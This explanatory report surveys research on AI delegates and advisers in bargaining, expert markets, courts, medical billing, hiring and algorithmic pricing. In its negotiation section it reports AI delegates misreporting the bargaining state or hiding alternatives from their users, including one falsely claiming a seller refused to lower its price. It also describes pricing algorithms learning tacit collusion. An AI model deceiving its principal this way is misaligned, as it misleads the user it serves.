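In a negotiation over price, the side with the better AI system usually gets somewhat better terms. In an experiment with real goods, the difference was about an eighth of the average price, and people with the weaker system showed little sign of noticing. Most of the evidence is about AI systems that bargain with each other on people's behalf. People who only take advice from an AI can ignore good advice or reject bad advice, so a gap in quality between advisers may matter less.

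### A market run by delegates

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was an experiment with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and a Claude delegate to trade for them. To set the delegate's instructions, Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price, and how the delegate should behave. The delegates then advertised goods, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the office messaging system. No human could step in or approve a deal.

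Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, but participants didn't learn which one until the end. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

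In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed 2.07 more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, or about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. In one case, an owner's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and for $38 with Haiku selling.

If the two price effects simply add up, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides would raise the price by only 23 cents. The better price is therefore a positional advantage, which almost disappears when both sides have the same model. The extra deals could be a productive advantage, since a trade normally benefits both sides, but some may be trades that Haiku users would otherwise have made. The real market had fewer deals than the other three, which averaged 199, so there is no sign that giving everyone Opus increased trade overall.

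The price estimates come only from completed deals, which were not a random sample. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the estimates may overstate how well it bargained. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums. Strangers with a house or a salary at stake may give their delegates tougher instructions. Both models came from the company that ran the experiment.

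### Would the losing side notice?

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look, because if the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a delegate that sold at high prices and bought at low ones would still average close to 4. Participants also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. This sample is too small to tell whether the split reflects chance or a real tendency to recognise the better result.

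Still, most people would struggle to detect such a gap. Outside an experiment, the bicycle's owner would see only the $38 price. Anthropic used 782 deals to estimate the effects on price, while the average participant in the real market made about five. A company that makes thousands of purchases can assign two models at random and compare the results, but an individual on the other side makes too few deals to do the same, and may never find out that a better delegate would have paid for itself.

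A delegate may also give its user a false picture of the bargaining. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight recent models. In the negotiations where the delegate could consult a user, played by another model, it misreported the state of the bargaining or left out an important alternative 13% of the time. The rate was 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. One delegate pressed its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, which the seller had never said.

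### Does the stronger model always win?

An earlier simulation suggested that sellers lose more than buyers when a weak model negotiates for them. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. The study compared deals between two DeepSeek-R1 agents with deals in which a weaker model replaced one of them. Weaker sellers received 9.5% less on average, and the worst received 14% less, while weaker buyers paid only 1% to 2% more.

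The average payment was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect the most expensive items. The weak models, which included GPT-3.5, were also old or small. But a gap of this size would matter to a business with thin margins. Like the shop that cut its prices in the earlier example, a dealer who pays $80 for something that usually sells for $100 would lose almost half the profit from such a gap.

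Tests with newer models show that the more capable model does not always get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The stronger model took the larger share when both came from the same developer, as in Project Deal, but general ability predicted the split poorly when they came from different developers. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other developers' best models, while Google's best model kept 48%. Project Deal could not have shown this because both of its models came from Anthropic.

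Stronger models reliably created more value for the two sides combined. Leaving aside losses from delay, the best models achieved 98.9% of the possible gains and the weakest group 91.0%. A firm with an excellent delegate may therefore lose some value when its supplier has a poor one, even if the firm takes a larger share of the smaller total.

The user's instructions matter too. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for delegates that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same goal, because their bonus depended on how much of the $4,000 their delegates won. They could test their instructions as often as they liked.

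The delegates' results varied at least as much as those of humans bargaining in the same setting, according to the paper's abstract. They should have been more alike if delegates simply replaced human quirks with competent bargaining. Personal characteristics of the people who wrote the delegates' instructions explained about 17% of the variation. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a page by eLLMo, attributes about 73% of the variation in the delegates' results to who wrote the instructions. eLLMo sells simulated shoppers and benefits from this conclusion. Its page gives the sample as 299 people with delegates and 304 who bargained themselves.

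Imas and colleagues report that better models made little difference in *Agentic Interactions*. In Project Deal, the model did matter, and telling a delegate to be aggressive had no detectable effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction. The results may differ because Claude interviewed everyone in Project Deal, which probably evened out people's skill at instructing a delegate, while participants in *Agentic Interactions* had to work out a whole strategy themselves.

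The content of an instruction probably also matters more than its tone. Liang and Xu varied how much the delegates were told they would lose by delaying, which affects how long it makes sense to hold out. This setting explained 90% of the variation in shares that their design could account for.

### How a better system wins money

Suppose the Camry's buyer and seller tend to settle halfway between their opening offers. If the seller opens at $21,500 and the buyer at $18,500, they agree on $20,000. If the seller opens at $20,500 instead, they agree on $19,500, so the seller loses $500 through the opening offer alone.

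In Pan and colleagues' simulations, the opening offer had a correlation of 0.39 with the payout (1 would be a perfect correlation), compared with 0.18 for making smaller concessions and 0.08 for presenting a flexible preference as a fixed demand. In Project Deal, for example, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. An adviser could have prevented most of that $30 loss by recommending a higher asking price.

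A negotiator can also gain by learning the other side's limit. A seller who learns that the buyer would have to pay $22,000 elsewhere can hold out for $21,500. In simulations by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, many AI buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to keep it secret unless necessary. Some then paid more than the retail price. Buyers also bargained less when they had more to spend, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. A user who tells an AI delegate "I can go up to $22,000" may therefore pay more than one who names a lower figure.

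However, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models and found that the better-informed side got the worse deal, the opposite of what game theory predicts. When the seller was better informed, the buyer's gain exceeded the seller's by 41% of the total gain available with Claude Opus 4.7 and by 17% with the small model Qwen3.5-9B. One possible explanation is that a model with more information proposes a price it judges reasonable, while one with less keeps pushing for a better price. If so, a model that is told the other side's limit also needs instructions on how to use it.

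Finally, a good negotiator knows when to walk away. The Camry's seller should refuse anything below $18,000, because the trade-in pays that much. Weak models often fail at this. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the best models. Some weak buyers in the earlier simulation instead kept haggling after the seller had named a final price, until they reached the 30-round limit.

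Holding out for a higher price also makes a deal less likely. Suppose the seller has a 60% chance of a deal at $21,000 and a 95% chance at $20,000. Asking $21,000 would gain $3,000 over the trade-in if the deal closed, or $1,800 on average, while asking $20,000 would gain $2,000, or $1,900 on average. In the simulation by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate of any seller but closed too few deals to lead in total profit. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that 12 of 13 models won more of the available gains as sellers than as buyers, but closed fewer deals as sellers.

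The toughest delegate is not necessarily the best. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition between delegates in which warmer ones tended to reach more deals and get better results, while longer conversations tended to end in deadlock. MIT Sloan reports that aggressive delegates sometimes won strong terms but were more likely to end with no deal. Warm delegates still had to argue for their own side's interests to do well.

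### What changes when a person decides?

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared advisers with delegates, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for both. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each player valued the colours differently and knew only their own values. On each turn, one player made an offer, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. A chip worth little to its owner could be worth a lot to someone else, so a trade could leave both better off.

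Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate moved for the player, who could not veto the move. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help. When asked which they would choose for another game, 44% of players picked the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no help. People who chose the adviser often mentioned keeping control. The researchers had deliberately not told players that the model outperformed humans at the game.

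The delegate was the most successful tool, although it was not the preferred one. Groups without AI in an earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), had achieved 53.7% of the largest possible total gain. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, to the coach by 2.6 and to the adviser by 0.6. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help.

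Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". The model proposed larger trades than people usually did, while people favoured cautious swaps that looked fair, such as one chip for one. Among players who asked the adviser for an offer, 29% changed it before sending. About 70% of players with the coach kept their original offer whatever the coach said.

The figures for accepted trades don't fit this explanation very well. The table shows how many trades were accepted and the two traders' average combined gain per trade.

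| Help available | Trades from offers made with AI | Average gain | Trades from offers made without AI | Average gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adviser | 158 | 3.20 | 157 | 2.68 |
| Delegate | 160 | 3.29 | 186 | 3.11 |

The trades that resulted from the adviser's offers were nearly as good and nearly as numerous as the delegate's, which suggests that people did not spoil those offers. Almost 90% of the difference in total gains came from offers that players made without help. Those unaided offers led to more and better trades when the delegate was available.

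Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that the delegates' good offers improved the whole market. Someone who never uses AI can still benefit by accepting an offer from another player's delegate. Players who made all their own offers in delegate games gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier study, and slightly more than the delegate's users. But the adviser produced equally good offers, and non-users in the adviser games showed no such gain. Good bargainers may instead have preferred to play for themselves when the only alternative was to give up control. The 21.6% gain also fell just short of statistical significance, even before any correction.

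Time pressure may also have made the adviser less useful. Players had 60 seconds for each offer, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond, which left them less time to read and consider its recommendation.

Players in the experiment used the adviser for 55% of their offers and sent about 71% of its suggestions unchanged, so only about 39% of offers went out as the model had written them. If people treat better advisers the same way, much of a better adviser's advantage will not show up in the offers the other side receives. The experiment did not pit a strong adviser against a weak one, because everyone in a group had access to the same model.

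A person's involvement can also make up for a weaker model. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, a delegate that could consult its user won 13.7% more on average than one given only written information about the user's preferences. The gain was 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 1.7% for the newer Claude Sonnet 5. A passive user who replied with phrases like "I'll leave it to you" added nothing. These users were AI models with clear goals, and real people may contribute less.

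The chip game also shows that one side's better system doesn't have to hurt the other. When two people haggle only over the price of a car, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. But when they also negotiate delivery and payment, a good delegate may find that the buyer would gladly wait a month and that the seller needs cash now. Both can then do better than they would have with a weaker delegate.

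### When the gap closes and when it lasts

In some parts of a negotiation, as in explaining a lease, a better model adds little once both sides have a good enough one. For example, the middle group of models in Liang and Xu's experiment already refused money-losing contracts almost every time. Even a firm with a weak delegate can protect itself with a few lines of ordinary software that compare the price with the cost before anyone signs.

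Posted prices also limit what a better negotiator can win. If a shop charges everyone the same price, the buyer's adviser only has to find the best offer. Competition between sellers has a similar effect. If another dealer offers the same Camry for $19,000, the range left to bargain over shrinks from $4,000 to $1,000, which is then the most a better delegate can win. Advice to get three quotes may therefore protect a buyer better than brilliant haggling with one seller. The seller can still gain from a better system for setting its posted prices.

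Some proposals for fairer markets would give both sides the same model. This would remove the gap in quality but would not guarantee an even split. When copies of one model negotiated with each other in Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer took 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's. A rule that gave everyone the same model could therefore favour buyers or sellers as a group, depending on the model. People would also still differ in how well they write instructions.

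The gap is more likely to last when the two sides are bargaining over a long contract, because its dozens of linked terms give a stronger model many chances to find an advantage.

Cost is not the main obstacle to catching up in everyday deals. A negotiation that used as many tokens as the lease review described earlier would cost 44 cents with a top model, while Opus gained about $2.50 on goods that sold for $20. Anyone who knew of such a gap and had access to the better model would have good reason to pay for it, and once both sides used it, the price advantage would largely disappear. But a company that gains $2.50 on each of 100,000 small deals earns $250,000, while each person on the other side loses too little to look into it.

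## Do AI advisers protect lay people against better-informed experts and institutions?

AI advisers give lay people some protection, but less than easier access to expert knowledge might suggest. At a Chinese hospital, patients who could consult a chatbot before their appointments received fewer prescriptions but more tests. In American federal courts, far more people now sue without a lawyer, and they win as rarely as before. On a marketplace for freelance programmers, AI writing tools seem to have made it harder for employers to tell good applicants from bad ones.

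### Why experts can overcharge

A car owner who hears a rattle usually doesn't know what is causing it or what the repair should cost. The mechanic both diagnoses the problem and sells the repair. Even if the rattle stops after a $500 replacement, the owner can't tell whether a $100 adjustment would have fixed it. Economists call such services credence goods, because the customer has to take the expert's word for what was needed.

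*Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023) lists health care, legal services, repairs and financial advice as credence goods. An expert can cheat by overproviding (e.g. replacing a filter that only needed cleaning) or by overcharging (e.g. cleaning the filter and billing for a new one). *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) also considers undertreatment, which means selling a cheap treatment that doesn't solve the problem.

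A second opinion makes the first two kinds of cheating riskier. Suppose a mechanic earns $60 on the repair a car needs and $150 on a bigger one it doesn't need. Customers who get a second opinion discover the lie and go elsewhere. If 30% of customers check, lying still earns an average of $105 per customer, but if more than 60% check, it earns less than the $60 from an honest repair. Few people check when it means driving to another garage and paying for another diagnosis. An AI adviser that reads the quote on the customer's phone could considerably raise the share who check.

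An imperfect adviser can still deter cheating, but more customers have to use it. If it catches only 80% of needless repairs, 75% of customers have to check before honesty is more profitable than cheating. The mechanic must also be unable to tell who will check, or he can be honest with those customers and cheat the rest. An expert who expects customers to reject any expensive diagnosis may also recommend too little. *Doing Less for More* (2025), a formal model of customers who look for a second recommendation, links their searching to undertreatment.

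Experts can use AI too. In Erlei's experimental markets, AI models that set prices and chose treatments earned substantially more than human experts, at the customers' expense.

### The case for optimism and its critics

The economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok argued in *The End of Asymmetric Information* (Cato Unbound, 2015) that technology was giving buyers and sellers roughly equal knowledge. Their first example was used cars. The economist George Akerlof had shown in 1970 how this market can fail when only sellers know the quality of their cars. Buyers offer the price of an average car, so owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the average car on sale gets worse. Yet Americans bought 40.5 million used cars in 2012, with the help of odometers and services that collect repair and accident records.

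Cowen and Tabarrok expected similar help against dishonest mechanics. A smartphone can read fault codes from a car's diagnostic port, so if the mechanic wants to replace a part but the phone shows no problem, the owner knows to ask someone else. They also imagined an AI that would read a company's confidential accounts for a potential buyer, report only whether the price was good, and then have its memory wiped. They concluded that much economic regulation addresses problems that have largely disappeared.

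Two economists who replied agreed that information was improving but doubted that it would become more equal. In *Let's Hope Not* (2015), Jeff Ely gave the example of a genetic test. The patient and the insurer may both see the result, but only the insurer has the data to predict what the patient's care will cost. Companies that sell information also have a reason to keep it exclusive, since buyers pay less for what everybody knows. Joshua Gans argued in *It's Not the End of Regulation* (2015) that whoever owns a monitoring system can use its records selectively. He added that people are more tempted to falsify readings when prices depend on them, so buyers may still need the law against tampering with odometers.

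Chatbots have weakened part of Ely's objection, because anyone with a test result or a contract can now get it explained. But chatbots cannot supply records that an insurer or hospital does not disclose.

### Does outside advice change what the expert does?

Experiments in German computer shops, done before chatbots were common, suggest that customers can lose money by revealing what they have read. Kerschbamer and colleagues loosened the memory modules in otherwise perfect laptops, a fault that a repairer can see on opening the case. Undercover customers took the laptops to about 120 shops. A website explaining computers' warning beeps listed two possible causes, the memory and the main board. Customers who mentioned neither paid €38 on average. Those who correctly suggested the memory paid an average of €45, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who suggested the main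 board paid an average of €67, excluding one bill of €450.

Mentioning a professional's opinion didn't help either. In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020) sent customers with broken computers to 103 shops. Customers who said another shop had already examined the computer paid about 20% more for a successful repair than those who did not. The shops may have assumed that someone visiting a second shop would accept any offer, or that someone who repeated a wrong diagnosis knew little about computers.

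In both experiments, customers revealed the outside opinion before the shop made its own diagnosis, and nobody used it to challenge a quote. A car owner may do better to let the mechanic recommend a repair first and then ask an AI adviser about it, though neither experiment tested this.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with an AI adviser at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. Overprescription is common in China, where public hospitals sell most medicines themselves. In June 2025, half of the patients who booked online with participating doctors received a link to a free chatbot, a general model adapted for health questions. Only 17% of them used it, but the offer still reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. It also raised the share that included diagnostic tests by 2.7 points,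 from 23%. Total spending did not change.

These changes matched the chatbot's advice. It usually attached warnings to medicines but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to developers' fear of legal liability. The patients therefore had some protection against unnecessary medicines but were, if anything, more exposed to unnecessary tests. The experiment found no sign of short-term harm but could not establish whether the patients were better off.

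The effects were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views and largely absent among those who emphasised strict authority. The adviser may therefore help least against the experts who are hardest to question.

Patients without the chatbot were no better protected when their doctor also saw patients who had it. This fits the mechanic example, in which a mechanic gains from honesty only once enough customers check. Chatbot users accounted for fewer than a tenth of the online-booked visits to participating doctors, so the doctors had little reason to change their habits. At that level of use, only people who consult the adviser benefit, and in this hospital they were more often young and employed.

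### Going to court without a lawyer

People who sue without a lawyer have to choose the right court, state facts that support a legal claim and answer the other side's motions. AI can draft all the documents they need for this. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented party stayed near 11% for almost two decades and then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 in 2026 as of May.

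Almost all the growth in self-representation came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, and was very small in complex areas such as patent law. AI-detection software flagged 18% of a sample of complaints from early 2026 but only one of 800 from 2019 to 2022. The sample included complaints by lawyers, so the 18% figure doesn't show how many self-represented people used AI.

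Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and it is hard to prove that AI caused the increase in self-represented filings. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes a sceptic, Tashea, who points to rising consumer debt and notes that these filings also grew by nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, around the Great Recession. Debt may have contributed this time, but the 2025 figure is nearly 80% above the old average, so a recession effect of similar size would explain only a small part of the increase.

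More people are getting into court, but their chances once there have changed little. Among cases that ended within 180 days, self-represented parties clearly won less than 1% both before and after AI became common. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23% of outcomes and dismissals from about 60% to 63%, while clear losses fell from 19% to 13%. Settlements grew from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500, so there were about two and a half extra dismissals for every extra settlement. The extra settlements may be worth a good deal to the people who get them, though a defendant may settle a weak claim just to avoid the cost of fighting it.

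A chatbot can also damage its user's case by inventing precedents. Erlei cites *Harber v HMRC*, a British tax case from 2023 in which a woman without a lawyer relied on court decisions that did not exist. Shah and Levy have not yet measured how common this is in American filings. A litigant can look up whether a decision exists, but needs some legal knowledge to judge whether it supports the argument.

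When people use AI to represent themselves, the other side and the court have more work. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 38% more docket entries each (filings, orders and other recorded events) in their first 180 days than before AI. Cases in which both sides had lawyers generated 23% more, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. The number of self-represented cases also rose, so their total entries per court increased by 158%. In Law & Inequality's *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, a writer who worked at a defence firm in Minneapolis says that complaints grew longer and looked more professional but remained legally unsound.

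So far, cases have not taken longer to finish. But the number of judges is nearly fixed, and current guidance bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. If filings keep growing, people with strong claims may eventually wait longer because so many others can file weak ones.

### Medical bills and refused claims

In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace, refused about 85 million claims for care from providers in their own networks, or 19% of such claims, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). The rate ranged from 3% to 36% depending on the insurer. People send ChatGPT nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance, according to OpenAI figures reported by HFMA, an association for health care finance managers. Patients can also use specialised tools. Kiowa County Press' *AI vs. AI* describes a free one from the non-profit Counterforce Health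 that reads the refusal letter, the patient's policy and medical research, and then drafts an appeal.

AI advisers are well suited to checking medical bills because patients hold many of the relevant documents. If a hospital has charged twice for one scan, the adviser can show the patient both lines. It is much harder to tell from the bill whether the scan was necessary.

The evidence that such advice works consists largely of individual cases. One man used Claude to challenge a $22,604 emergency-room bill sent to his partner and then helped other patients contest theirs. DistilINFO reports that some of those patients gave up and others were still waiting for an answer. *Patients use chatbots to fight medical bills* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that experts who reviewed patients' chatbot conversations found the advice was sometimes wrong about the law or how insurers work.

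Patients are also entering a dispute in which hospitals and insurers already use AI. Hospitals use it to turn doctors' notes into billing codes, which determine how much the insurer pays. Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million* reports that the insurers' association Blue Cross Blue Shield linked $663 million of inpatient spending over three years to AI coding tools, or about $11 for each of the 62 million members of the plans it studied. The association also estimates that about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 came from more intensive coding without any increase in care, according to HealthLeaders. That estimate includes intensive coding done without AI.

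Insurers have an obvious interest in these conclusions. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and says they ignore other causes, including an ageing population. A doctor who used to leave out a patient's second illness may now record it, and the higher bill would then be more accurate.

Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs* describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report that partly supports the insurers' view. The report concludes that AI, as currently used, saves administrative work but probably raises costs. Some insurers have responded to the higher costs with across-the-board cuts, paying for a lower level of care than hospitals bill for. Suppose AI raises one hospital's bills by 5% and an insurer then cuts every hospital's payments by 5%. The hospital with AI receives about the same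 as before, while a hospital without it loses 5%. Each hospital now needs the software to keep its income steady, as in the earlier contest for a contract.

AI may let patients write an insurance appeal in minutes instead of an evening, but insurers can also use it to send refusals and replies more cheaply. A better appeal helps mainly if the person who reads it will look at the facts and can overturn the refusal.

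### When a good application stops revealing ability

A layperson disputing a bill lacks general knowledge, which AI can supply. But an employer choosing between applicants it doesn't know needs information about those particular people. The applicants know more about themselves than the employer does, and AI can help weak applicants look like strong ones.

Before AI, a carefully tailored application was informative because it took effort. Suppose two programmers apply for a small job and value their time at $20 an hour. The better one understands the task and can write a tailored proposal in 5 minutes, which costs $1.67. The weaker one needs 30 minutes, which costs $10. If a tailored proposal raises either applicant's expected earnings by $5, only the better programmer will write one. The employer can then pick the better programmer without knowing anything about code. With AI, each can produce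 a tailored proposal in one minute, for 33 cents, so both do, and the employer can no longer tell them apart by their proposals.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found this pattern on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for jobs and send a short written proposal with each bid. They studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a programmer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26. Programmers who spent longer on a proposal usually got a higher score, and higher-scoring programmers were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired.

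By 2024, the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, but the same advantage in score was worth only about $15. Scores no longer predicted whether the programmer would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that had taken more time scored lower. Employers also had more applications to read, an average of 63 per job instead of 29.

To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of programmers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able programmers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers had little except price to compare. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires.

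The simulation probably overstates the change so far, because real employers still placed some value on a good proposal in 2024. It also leaves out AI's other effects, such as helping weaker programmers write better code. Employers filling permanent posts usually interview people, so they depend less on the letter.

Ratings from past customers are an alternative to letters, but on Freelancer.com, reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Ratings were more useful for the repair shops that Kerschbamer and colleagues studied, where shops with more bad ratings charged more for the same simple repair. On Yelp, this held only for reviews that the site's filter classified as reliable. Among the reviews it classified as unreliable, shops with more praise charged higher prices. AI also makes fake praise easier to write, so customers may come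 to depend more on such filters.

Tests of actual work are harder to fake. An employer can pay a few applicants to do a small part of the job, or ask them to explain their code in a live conversation. Both take employers and applicants more time than a letter did.

Someone in a dispute with a better-informed party can collect evidence whose value doesn't depend on good writing. Gans suggested in 2015 that when one side records what happens, the other should keep its own record. A tenant's dated photographs of a leak, or a patient's notes from an appointment, give an AI adviser facts to work with and give a judge or insurer something to check besides a well-written letter.

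## What happens to competition when rivals use the same adviser?

Prices can rise when competing sellers take advice from the same pricing system, even if they never talk to each other. Petrol stations in Germany earned higher margins after adopting pricing software, but only where they had competitors. American landlords who shared software added an estimated $25 a month to rents by coordinating, although the software also helped them cut rents faster in downturns.

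In the earlier example, two firms bid for a contract independently. But if competitors use the same adviser, it can link their decisions even when they have no contact with each other. Of these shared advisers, economists and courts have most closely examined purpose-built pricing tools, not general language models.

### Three routes to higher prices

An adviser can pool rivals' private data. Suppose two landlords on the same street each have a few empty flats and are considering offering a free month's rent. Normally neither knows how many flats the other has left, and each worries about losing tenants. If both use software that reads their leases, it can detect that both buildings are nearly full and advise each landlord against the discount. It can also react quickly when one landlord quietly offers a better deal, which reduces what that landlord gains from the offer.

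A developer that designs a pricing algorithm for many clients can also change prices, even if it never uses one client's data to advise another. A firm that writes its own pricing software wants to win customers from its rivals, whereas a developer that sells to the firm and its rivals wants an algorithm that does well against copies of itself.

Finally, competitors can each run separate software that learns by trial and error not to undercut the others. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their algorithms could not communicate, and each was programmed only to increase its own profit, but they still learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and then all gradually returned to the high price.

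### One developer with many clients

Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, models a developer that wants only to maximise its income from selling a pricing algorithm. The algorithm can follow changes in demand that the firms cannot track. The developer chooses a design and a fixed fee, two competing firms decide whether to buy, and then prices are set. The model excludes fees that depend on the firms' profits and algorithms that can check whether the rival has also bought, either of which could let the developer run a cartel.

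Harrington found that the developer would not raise the average price but would make prices react more strongly to demand, so that they are higher when demand is strong and lower when it is weak. Industry profit rises and buyers are worse off. The effect is larger when the firms' products are more alike.

Suppose, for example, that two sellers have no costs and each sells q = a − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Demand is strong (a = 12) or weak (a = 6) with equal chance. If both sellers can observe demand and set prices independently, they charge 4 when it is strong and 2 when it is weak. Now suppose they both use a developer's algorithm that charges 4.5 and 1.5. These prices are only illustrative, but they keep the average at 3, as in Harrington's result.

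The table also shows the results when sellers cannot observe demand and when they form a cartel. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would be willing to pay minus what they pay.

| How the sellers set prices | Price, strong demand | Price, weak demand | Average industry profit | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without observing demand | 3 | 3 | 36 | 45 |
| Independently, observing demand | 4 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
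| With the developer's algorithm | 4.5 | 1.5 | 40.5 | 38.25 |
| As a cartel | 6 | 3 | 45 | 22.5 |

Compared with independent pricing, the developer's algorithm costs buyers 7.75 when demand is strong and saves them 4.25 when it is weak. The loss is larger than the saving because buyers purchase more when demand is strong. On average they lose 1.75, a tenth of what a cartel would cost them.

The developer leaves the average price unchanged because raising it would help a seller without the algorithm more than one with it, which would reduce the fee the developer could charge. A seller without the algorithm cannot observe demand, so it always charges 3, and it earns 18 on average against a rival that has the algorithm. If the algorithm charged the independent prices of 4 and 2, a seller that bought it would earn 20, so the developer could charge a fee of up to 2. With prices of 4.5 and 1.5,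 the seller would earn 20.25 and the fee could rise to 2.25. If the developer instead added 0.5 to both independent prices, a seller with the algorithm would earn 21.25, but one without it could undercut its rival and earn about 19.5, so the highest possible fee would fall to about 1.7.

Harrington assumes that firms cannot alter the algorithm's prices, which makes it a delegate rather than an adviser. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, let firms reject its recommendations. In the example, a seller whose rival charges 4.5 would earn the most by charging about 4.1. The developer can discourage such undercutting by threatening to drop clients who ignore its advice. The average price still does not rise, but prices again react more to demand than they would under independent design.

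Harrington had worked for a defendant in a lawsuit over such software, though nobody connected with the lawsuit funded or reviewed the paper. The finding that the average price does not rise also depends on the developer's aim. In other models that Harrington and Ortner cite, the developer maximises its clients' joint profits, and prices rise above the competitive level.

The same small market shows how separate algorithms could sustain a high price without a common developer. Suppose demand is strong and both algorithms have learned to charge the cartel's price of 6, which earns each of them 36 a round. One could cut its price to 4.5 and earn 40.5 for one round. If the other responded by charging 4 for the next two rounds, the first could earn at most 32 in each, so it would gain 4.5 from the cut and then lose 8. An algorithm that experiments for long enough can learn that such a cut reduces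 its total profit.

### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German petrol stations, which gained wide access to pricing software in 2017. There was no record of which stations had adopted it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

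A station might adopt the software because its local market was already changing, so a simple before-and-after comparison could be misleading. Assad and colleagues therefore used differences in adoption that came from decisions at the brands' headquarters rather than at individual stations.

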